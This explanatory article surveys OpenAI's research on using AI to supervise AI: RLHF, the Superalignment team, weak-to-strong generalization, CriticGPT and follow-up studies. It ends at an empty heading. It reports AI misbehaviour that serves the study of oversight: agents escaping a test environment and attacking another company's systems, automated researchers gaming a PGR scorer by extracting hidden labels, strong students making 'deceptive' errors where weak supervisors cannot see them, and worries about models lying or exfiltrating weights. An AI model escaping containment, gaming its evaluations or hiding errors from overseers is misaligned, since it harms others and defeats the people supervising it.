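# OpenAI on using AI to supervise AI: weak-to-strong generalization, CriticGPT, rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment

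## Why does OpenAI want AI to help supervise AI, and what role does it give people?

OpenAI trains its language models partly on judgments, such as which of two answers is better or whether a request should be refused. For years, people made nearly all of these judgments. Between December 2023 and December 2024, OpenAI researchers published four papers on what to do when human judgment is too weak, too slow or too costly for the task. In the weak-to-strong generalization paper, strong models learned from labels produced by weaker ones. CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, helped human reviewers find bugs. Rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment both use AI graders to apply policies that people wrote.

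OpenAI wants AI to help supervise AI partly because human raters are slow and cost money. But the reason it has given most consistently since 2022 is that it expects its models to produce work that people cannot reliably judge. That would be a serious problem because of the role human ratings play in training.

### How human ratings train a model

A newly pretrained language model has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers first correct this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to imitate good answers to example prompts. But someone has to write or select the examples, and the examples do not show the model which of two passable answers is better.

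Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that comparison. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg until the yolk is hard. The model writes two answers: A gives about ten minutes, B gives forty. Two people read both and prefer A. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r, the score. The standard version assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

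P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual votes as probable as possible. If two votes both go to A, training widens the gap between r(A) and r(B), and if they split, it pulls the scores together, because equal scores mean each answer has a probability of one half of being preferred. After many thousands of such comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated. In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

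So people never see most of the answers that shape the chatbot. They rate a sample, and a model fitted to their ratings rates the rest. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), a post by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, reports that people preferred InstructGPT, an early family of models trained this way, to a pretrained model a hundred times larger. The fine-tuning took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3, and about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

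Suppose the same two raters compare two versions of a two-thousand-line payroll program. Version A has neat comments and a confident explanation, but it underpays anyone who changes jobs in the middle of a month. Version B is untidy but correct. Neither rater finds the error, so both vote for A, and the reward model learns to score tidiness and confidence highly. Hiring more raters would help if their mistakes were random, but here they would all miss the same bug for the same reason. Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse by favouring whatever scores well, including answers that only look right. OpenAI called this a fundamental limitation of RLHF, because the method assumes that people can evaluate the work accurately, and where they can't, a model might learn to tell them what they want to hear.

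### Letting models help with the judging

An obvious response is to have models do some of the judging. AI feedback means a model's ratings, labels or critiques of a model's output. Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge outputs too hard for them to judge unaided. The two overlap. If a model points the payroll raters to the faulty line, that is both AI feedback and scalable oversight. If a model scores the program and the score goes straight into training, that is AI feedback but not scalable oversight, because it doesn't help people judge the program.

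In the 2022 post, Leike, Schulman and Wu divided OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems follow human intent) into three parts: training models with human feedback, training models to help people evaluate, and training models to do alignment research. OpenAI had already begun work on the second part. One model wrote chapter summaries so that people could assess a summary of a whole book without having read it. Another browsed the web and supplied quotes and links for checking facts, and a third wrote critiques of its own output.

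Automating alignment research was a much bolder proposal. OpenAI knew of no solution to the alignment problem that would keep working however capable models became, and it thought finding one would be very hard. It proposed instead to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and to have that system look for solutions. Human researchers would gradually shift from producing research to reviewing it. The stated goal was to "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor required for alignment research". The plan depends on the premise that evaluating such research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance.

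Leike, Schulman and Wu raised serious objections to their own plan. An AI assistant with a subtle bias could spread that bias through every evaluation it helped with. Worse, the least capable model useful for alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it was aligned first, in which case the plan would provide little help when it was most needed. Their only answer to this was the hope that narrower systems, at human level only in the relevant skills, would be easier to align than general ones.

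### The Superalignment team

OpenAI turned the proposal into a programme in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. The team's task was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI set aside 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" for this work. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips.

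The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems step by step. Before that, the team needed a training signal for the researcher, which would come from scalable oversight and from studying how models apply what they learn on tasks people can supervise to tasks people cannot. It also had to validate the resulting model through automated searches for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them. The first paper, on weak-to-strong generalization, appeared that December, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) reported.

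In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from the same summer, Daniel Filan pressed Leike on how people would check the automated researcher's work. Leike wanted to give it small, self-contained tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, or looking at results and suggesting what to do next. A person can judge each piece as it arrives, for instance by asking whether a proposed direction looks better than any they would have thought of, without waiting years to learn whether the project succeeded. Leike compared this with OpenAI's work on mathematics, in which human raters marked every step of a solution. The usual method rewards only the right final answer. A system trained step by step might be less capable than one trained on final results alone, but Leike thought the loss acceptable because an automated researcher used in-house does not have to compete in a market.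 The team would also measure how good the model was at lying coherently, or at copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's control.

Filan saw a tension here, because much of the difficulty of alignment research lies in seeing what is worth doing, and it is not obvious that anyone can divide that into small tasks. Leike replied that the model's instructions could include the broader goals. Checking the work would also be hard, because Leike wanted AI to do 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks. If people do one task in a hundred, each person is responsible for a hundred times as much work as before. Leike conceded that with millions of virtual researchers there would be "no way you'll be able to look at all of it". The plan therefore relied on scalable oversight, which Leike defined as using AI "to assist human evaluation on difficult tasks". The announcement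 had described it more loosely, as AI helping with the "evaluation of other AI systems", and had not mentioned people. In the long run, some people would still try to understand at a high level what the AI was doing, and Leike told Filan that humans "should always stay in the loop somehow".

The "somehow" leaves a lot unspecified. Leike again justified leaving it open by arguing that evaluation is easier than generation, as Leike also told Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours that year. This is clearly true for many tasks, such as sudoku, where anybody can check a finished puzzle. It is less clear for alignment research, which Leike told Filan is vague and confusing, with experts disagreeing about which directions are promising. Experts who can't agree about one another's proposals may not be much better at evaluating an AI's.

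In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and within days the company dissolved the team, which was less than a year old, and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike said publicly that safety had become a lower priority than products and that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. The CriticGPT paper came out the following month.

### OpenAI's position since 2025

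OpenAI kept the idea after the team ended. *How we think about safety and alignment*, its statement of principles from early 2025, lists human control as one of five principles and commits the company to developing ways for people to express their intent and supervise AI "even as AI capabilities scale beyond human capabilities". It says that society should set the broad bounds on what AI may do, and that models should reason about explicit policies written by people and ask human supervisors when unsure. The document also describes AI helping to supervise AI. OpenAI credited AI-written critiques with helping people notice flaws, and reported that it already used GPT-4 to make moderation decisions and help develop content policy. It believed that greater machine intelligence could help align superintelligence, but said this was "not yet proven".

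By September 2026, OpenAI had returned to the idea of an automated researcher and broadened its scope. The 2023 system was to work on alignment, while *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a planned system that would advance "deep learning and alignment" under human supervision. OpenAI reported that it had reached its intermediate goal, an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it was making strong progress towards a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August, its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported this as three days of research output, but OpenAI was counting effort, measured by how long the agents ran, rather than output.

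OpenAI says people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Some of its figures support this. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But OpenAI used an AI classifier to measure success rates, on tasks where the true outcome could be established, so the evidence about how much the agents still need people depends partly on a model's judgment. The company also admitted that it does not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI with little human help), and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

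Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, was blunter the same day in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He described a core method of current alignment training, in which a judge, usually an AI, scores a model's actions for consistency with a written specification or a model of preferences. He considered the method very effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on how many kinds of situation the oversight in training has covered. His example was an incident that summer in which, as Kahn reported, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but went far beyond the task in other ways, against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. For Pachocki, the hard part of automating AI research is doing it in a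 way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's public written standard for how its models should behave. The standard now follows five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Models should use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those, and users direct the model's work within both. The company also retired much of the detailed guidance on style. Relying more on values makes the standard's meaning depend more on whoever applies it, which is increasingly a model.

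### Three jobs for human judgment

"Human control" can mean several things here, because training uses human judgment in three ways. Someone has to write the standard, such as the instruction sheet that tells the egg raters to put accuracy before charm. A person or a model then has to judge individual outputs against it. When a model does this, someone should check its judgments, for instance by rating a fresh sample by hand and looking for the kinds of cases the model gets wrong.

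A company can hand one of these jobs to AI and keep people in the others, so the same system can be a "replacement" in one job and an "amplifier" in another. An AI grader that scores a million answers against a page of rules replaces the people who would have rated them. It also amplifies whoever wrote the rules, because their decisions now apply to a million answers without being filtered through hired raters' varying opinions. A critic that points to a bug but leaves the verdict to a human reviewer amplifies the reviewer without replacing anyone.

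According to OpenAI, people still write most of the rules, though GPT-4 has helped with content policy, and models already do much of the grading. Checking the grader is the least settled of these three jobs. The other two depend on it, because a written rule controls a model only as far as the grader applies it correctly, and someone has to find out whether it does.

The four papers cover these jobs very unevenly. Different groups of researchers wrote them to address different problems, and none of the papers is a statement of company policy. A method that one group tried in 2024 may not reflect what OpenAI as a whole believes about the role of human judgment.

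## Can a strong model learn the right behaviour from a weaker supervisor?

Suppose nobody can help the payroll raters find bugs, and their flawed votes are the only training data. A model trained on those votes might still learn to prefer correct programs if it can already distinguish them from incorrect ones and enough of the votes are correct. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this for the Superalignment team in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

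OpenAI's researchers could not directly test how well people would supervise a superhuman model, because they would have needed a model better than people at the task and an independent way of knowing the right answers. Instead, they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model. The small model judges the large one's tasks badly, as people might judge superhuman work badly, but the researchers have the correct answers and can measure how much harm the bad judgments do.

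### Three training runs

All the language models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. The largest took roughly ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. Burns and colleagues use "GPT-2-level" supervisor to mean a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.

The researchers split a set of questions with known yes-or-no answers in half. They first fine-tune the small model on the true answers to one half, which makes it the weak supervisor. It then answers the other half, and its answers, mistakes included, become the weak labels. Next, they fine-tune the large model on those weak labels, which makes it the strong student. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when its training labels are correct.

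The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative score. PGR measures how well the supervision worked, but it is a poor measure of how good the student is, because scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5.

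### What the students recovered

Strong models outperformed their weaker supervisors in almost every setting, even with plain fine-tuning on their labels, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task.

The best results came from 22 language datasets covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it, but their detailed results show a median of only about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Larger students generally recovered more.

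In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors and fell as the student grew. Training on weak labels left some large students worse at the puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training.

The third task was to train reward models on the human preference data that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. The student usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the student and supervisor were fairly close in size. This is the most worrying result, because reward modelling is the only one of the three tasks that OpenAI's alignment training depends on.

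### Does the student copy the supervisor's mistakes?

Students' improvement on their supervisors is surprising, because plain fine-tuning rewards them only for matching their supervisors' labels. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would copy every error, and PGR would be zero. But the researchers trained the students briefly on limited data, which favours rules that are easy for the student to learn.

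A small model might, for example, label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and get most of the sarcastic ones wrong. A large model trained on those labels has already read vast numbers of reviews and can recognize sarcasm. It can match most of the labels by judging whether each review is favourable, which requires almost no learning. To match them all, it would have to learn from scratch how someone who misses sarcasm would judge the reviews. On this account, the labels only indicate which of the many things the large model already knows about reviews is wanted, and a rough indication may be enough.

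The student does copy some errors, though. In the earlier example of a student with 75% accuracy, the supervisor gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. If the student keeps the 60 right answers and corrects 15 of the wrong ones, the two models agree on 85 questions, including 25 that both get wrong. A perfect student would agree with the supervisor on only 60, so any higher agreement means the two share some errors. Burns and colleagues often found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy with plain fine-tuning.

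A student might have made some of those mistakes anyway, but the way its accuracy changed during training also suggests copying. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the true answers often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but the researchers call this cheating because finding the peak requires the true answers. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

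How much a student improves on its supervisor depends as much on the kind of errors the supervisor makes as on how many it makes. In one experiment, the researchers built supervisors whose judgments the student could reproduce every time, and the student barely improved on them. When they instead made equally inaccurate labels by flipping correct answers at random, the student did far better than its labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. If human raters all miss the same bug, their errors are closer to those of the reproducible supervisors.

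*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answers beyond what their accuracy alone would predict, using 12 pairs of openly available models and 15 of the same language datasets. The more alike the supervisor and student were, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models, and after controlling for them it was −0.35.

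They also found that the student does learn something from the supervisor. Students correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. So the ceiling in the PGR formula isn't a true upper limit, and a supervisor with different strengths is worth having even if it is weaker overall. But such supervisors may become scarcer. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that errors became more similar as capability rose. If a developer replaces human supervisors with models, supervisor and student may increasingly make the same mistakes, and the developer couldn't tell from the labels.

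### Getting more from the same weak labels

Burns and colleagues tried three main remedies. The most successful, the confidence loss, lets the student hold to its own view when it disagrees with the supervisor. Training pushes the student's prediction towards a target, which in plain fine-tuning is just the weak label. The confidence loss mixes in the student's own answer, rounded to a firm yes (1) or no (0):

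target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor assigns a probability of 0.3 that a review is favourable, while the student assigns 0.8, which rounds to 1. If α, the weight on the student's rounded prediction, is 0.75, the highest value the researchers used, the training target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This target keeps the student close to its original 0.8, whereas plain fine-tuning would pull it towards 0.3. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns mainly from the weak labels at first.

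With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's summary of the work, puts the resulting model somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning with small students, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. At full strength, it gives the student's own answer three times the weight of the supervisor's label. This helps when the student is right, but it makes a confidently wrong student even more confident in its mistake.

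Bootstrapping replaces one large jump in model size with several small ones. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest. In chess, where students learned well only from supervisors close to their own size, two intermediate models improved recovery considerably. The gains on the language tasks were small, and reward modelling did not improve. The Superalignment plan also relied on using each aligned system to help align a more capable one.

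Generative fine-tuning did help reward modelling. Before showing the student any weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including good and bad answers, without telling it which ones people preferred. This was meant to make the relevant concepts more prominent in the model. PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, and reached about 30–40% when the researchers also used the "cheating" early stop. However, some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the student may have received help from the text that a weak supervisor could not provide.

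None of the three methods worked everywhere, and Burns and colleagues presented them as proofs of concept rather than methods to deploy. They also tried discarding the labels the supervisor was least confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very poor. Selection worked much better in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), which scores each weak label for reliability and filters the training data by the scores. In world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained this way matched and sometimes beat students trained on true labels. The low recoveries of 2023 were therefore not a fixed limit, at least on tasks with definite answers.

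### Where the analogy may fail

Burns and colleagues name two main ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem. The first is that future models may imitate human errors very easily. A language model pretrained on human writing gets a lot of practice predicting what people will say, but hardly any predicting the mistakes of a particular small model. A superhuman model could learn to predict what the rater would think as easily as what is true, and the rater's view would fit the labels better.

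The researchers tested an extreme version by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's opinion, so the student could match the labels simply by repeating it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. A real rater's opinion would not appear in the prompt, so a future model would have to infer it, but reward models are trained to do that.

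The second difference is that pretraining data contains human-level answers. GPT-4 was probably pretrained on many science questions much like those in the tests, along with correct answers, so a weak supervisor only had to bring out something already covered in pretraining. There may be no such examples of superhuman abilities.

To check this, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with image models. AlexNet, an older image classifier, supervised two models that had learned from pictures without category labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The stronger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 42%. The other student's PGR was about 58%. So weak supervision can bring out knowledge that nobody labelled for the model. But people can name what is in these pictures, so the experiment can't show whether the same would hold for concepts that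 people don't have.

### Generalizing beyond human supervision

Burns and colleagues concluded, mainly from the reward-modelling results, that naive RLHF, which uses no extra technique to deal with the raters' weakness, will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. OpenAI wrote more cautiously in its summary that naive RLHF "could" scale poorly. The experiments support this worry but don't settle it, because the researchers measured only the reward models' accuracy and never trained a chatbot against one. The low PGR figures may even understate the problem, since reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's errors.

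"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also distinguishes its approach from scalable oversight, which tries to improve human supervision. Its approach leaves the supervision as it is and relies on the model to go beyond it. People still indicate what they want by supplying labels, but on the hardest cases they no longer check whether the model has understood.

Leike, one of the paper's authors, was not a fan of using the method on tasks nobody can check. Leike's blog post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* called this a "leap of faith on generalization". A superhuman model would probably understand when people were taking that leap, which would make it a natural moment for the model to turn on them. Leike preferred to combine the method with scalable oversight. For example, people might label data with AI assistance, and a strong reward model could generalize from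 those better labels. Or developers could train a model by scalable oversight and use a weak-to-strong reward model as a separate check on it.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, looked for an early form of the behaviour Leike feared. They trained strong models on a weak model's harmlessness labels while adding a second objective that conflicted with harmlessness. In one version this objective directly rewarded harmful judgments, and in another it taught helpfulness. They then looked at the cases that the strong model got right without the second objective but wrong with it. Their "deception score" is the share of these new errors on cases where the strong model knows the answer and the supervisor does not, so the supervisor could not notice them.

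Such errors appeared in almost all the experiments, and their share grew with the gap between the two models. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model only partly reduced the problem. "Deception" is a strong word for this, since the score measures where errors occur and gives no evidence of intent. A stronger student also knows more that its supervisor doesn't, so a larger share of its errors would fall in those areas even by chance. The errors are dangerous even without intent, because a supervisor that checks only the cases it understands would miss them.

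Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tried the combination Leike favoured, using debate between strong models to inform the weak one. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they gave a weak model the arguments from these debates while training it on true labels, then used its labels to train the strong model. This improved the strong model's alignment on OpenAI's language tasks. The debates helped the weak model extract reliable information from a strong model that could not simply be trusted, and combining several weak models made the labels more robust.

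Debate doesn't always help, though. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem and a critic, running on the same model, agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when the proposer argued unopposed, on a measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues did not train a student on the improved judgments.

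### AI agents working on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic, another AI company, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents did weak-to-strong research themselves. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper, co-wrote it. The researchers gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a small model as supervisor, a larger one as student and a set of chat preferences for the student to learn. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score.

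Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The 0.97 is probably inflated, because the agents had unlimited submissions and could keep adjusting their methods to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports results on new data, which are a better guide. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods in Anthropic's production training of Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

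The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and skipped the supervisor. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted true labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and concluded that people must inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

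This is close to the automated alignment researcher that Leike described in 2023, applied to a problem chosen because progress is unusually easy to measure. But computing PGR requires true labels, which may not exist for work that people cannot judge. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

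## Do people catch more mistakes when an AI critic helps them?

In weak-to-strong training, the student has to learn the task despite the supervisor's mistakes in the labels. OpenAI has also tried to help the supervisor make fewer mistakes by using a critic, a model trained to write comments pointing out errors in an answer. It first tested the idea on a task people can already do, finding flaws in summaries of short texts. William Saunders, Leike and two colleagues described the results in OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). People who saw eight model-written critiques of each summary found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than people who saw none. People spotted deliberately planted flaws 45% of the time with critiques, up from 27% without them. But the models were better at recognizing that their own answers were flawed than at explaining what was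 wrong, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models.

### Training on planted bugs

Two years later, the Superalignment team moved on to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that reads a programming question and an answer, then quotes parts of the code and comments on them.

In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT had to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". Its solution checks whether the file's full path starts with the text "/safedir". The path "/safedir-private/passwords.txt" starts with the same text, so the function would open that file too. CriticGPT quoted the faulty check and warned that similarly named directories would get past it, as would symbolic links, which redirect from one location to another. It suggested a function that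 compares the paths directory by directory, which fixes the first problem but doesn't by itself fix the second. CriticGPT also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, although the task didn't require anything more.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, as it did ChatGPT, but critiques are hard to rate. A rater may not know whether an obscure bug reported by the critic is real, and may overlook the same bugs the critic does. So McAleese and colleagues first had contractors plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in a code review. In one case, the original code created several separate lists, while the altered code created several references to a single list, so editing one would change them all. To keep the bugs difficult, contractors tested each one on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three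 attempts.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained CriticGPT's reward model on the overall ratings.

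Knowing the bug in advance made the raters more consistent. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, which the researchers attribute to raters disagreeing more about which critique was better. GPT-4 stood in for the human raters in that comparison. The researchers estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs without the critic training.

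### Choosing between missed bugs and false alarms

A critic that makes more comments catches more bugs, but it also raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues adjust the balance with a search that runs while CriticGPT is writing. The search makes the model begin a comment by quoting some of the code, and the model writes four versions. The reward model keeps the best two, and the model extends each of them in four ways with another quotation and comment. Four rounds produce 28 candidate critiques (4 + 8 + 8 + 8), and the search picks the one with the highest total:

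total = reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a short critique scores 2.0 and quotes two passages, while a long one scores 1.4 and quotes five. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique wins 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins 2.9 to 2.6. Changing the bonus therefore makes the critiques more cautious or more thorough without retraining the critic. The standard version of CriticGPT quoted four passages on average. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant collecting human ratings and training a model for each setting.

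### How the critic compared with contractors

The human critiques came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per task. Other contractors from the pool then compared the human and model critiques without knowing which was which.

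CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time, but it had trained on bugs of this kind. The naturally occurring bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier contractor had noticed, are a better guide to ordinary use. On those, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement, also gives a figure of 63%, but for CriticGPT compared with ordinary ChatGPT.

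Even the natural bugs were ones that a person had already caught, so the test provides little evidence about the bugs that people miss, where a critic would be most useful.

The contractors did worse partly because they wrote shorter reviews. McAleese and colleagues considered this the biggest reason, ahead of unfamiliarity with particular code libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. So some of the critic's advantage comes from thoroughness that a more patient reviewer could match. The researchers thought some people could surely beat the models, but these contractors were typical of those OpenAI used.

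McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

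The two percentages describe different sets of answers, so they don't show that critics make people four times as good at finding mistakes. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic flagged 250 out of 1,000 answers, 24% of those would be 60 answers, which is 6% of the thousand and no better than the second raters did alone. McAleese and colleagues do not report how many answers the critic flagged. A rater who has just read a criticism may also mark an answer down more readily, whether or not the criticism is right. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors that the first raters had missed, in subjects it had not specifically trained on, and it can direct people to answers worth a second look.

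### What the person adds

To test human-critic teams, OpenAI gave contractors a form pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, delete, edit or add to. Their critiques were considerably more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and raters preferred them about 60% of the time.

However, the teams were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. CriticGPT's critiques beat those of unaided contractors in 63% of cases, slightly more often than the teams' critiques did, although the margins of error overlap. Adding a person improved accuracy. Teams invented fewer bugs and made fewer nitpicks than CriticGPT alone, though still more than unaided people. They also balanced thoroughness against false alarms better than the model alone could at any search setting.

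The contractors' edits fit this. They often deleted the critic's comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. In practice, the critic looked for problems and the person threw out the bad suggestions. This is still a form of amplification, but it gives the person a narrower role than "human-machine team" suggests, and it depends on the person being able to recognize the critic's mistakes.

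If critics become more precise, people will have fewer wrong comments to delete. Suppose a critic makes five comments and two are wrong. A careful reviewer can improve the critique a lot by deleting those two. If only one comment in fifty is wrong, the reviewer has to check all fifty to find it, and may delete some correct comments too. A company looking only at the quality of the critiques would then have little reason to keep paying the reviewer.

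This might not happen, for two reasons. A developer could use the extra precision to make the critic search more aggressively, which would catch more bugs but bring back false alarms for people to remove. Contractors might also find more bugs themselves if they reviewed the code before seeing the critique, because a form that already contains four plausible comments may discourage them from searching further. But as the code gets harder, people will also find it harder to tell a real bug from an invented one. OpenAI's announcement acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs, and that some answers may be too complex for even an expert with a model's help to judge.

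### Do better critiques lead to better models?

OpenAI built CriticGPT to improve the ratings used in RLHF, but McAleese and colleagues never tested whether using it produces a better model. They considered the test too expensive because it would have required training one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and then to a better model.

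They gave one reason the assumption might be wrong, which is that critics may remove some human biases but add new ones that, if consistent, could make RLHF worse. Suppose a critic always flags missing error messages and always misses mistakes in date calculations. The payroll raters might have missed different bugs on their own, but with the critic they may all mark down the same harmless omission and approve the same underpayment.

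In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe an experiment that tested human judgment more directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition programming problem, one that passed its automated tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. People clearly needed help with this task, but critiques did not help them significantly. The critic was an early version without the search step, and a stronger one might have helped. The researchers suspect that the critic was outmatched, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that would fool people but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

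The code in the main experiments was also quite short, typically well under a hundred lines, with no projects spread over several files. The researchers did not study bugs with causes in several places. The planted bugs were not representative of the errors that models make. CriticGPT learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and without the search it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant more realistic bugs.

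*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) has since provided better test material. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed solutions. Researchers can use the notes to check whether a critic that rejects a flawed solution found the actual error or rejected it for a bad reason. Some of the flaws are still artificial, because models or experts wrote them on purpose.

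### AI review at OpenAI since CriticGPT

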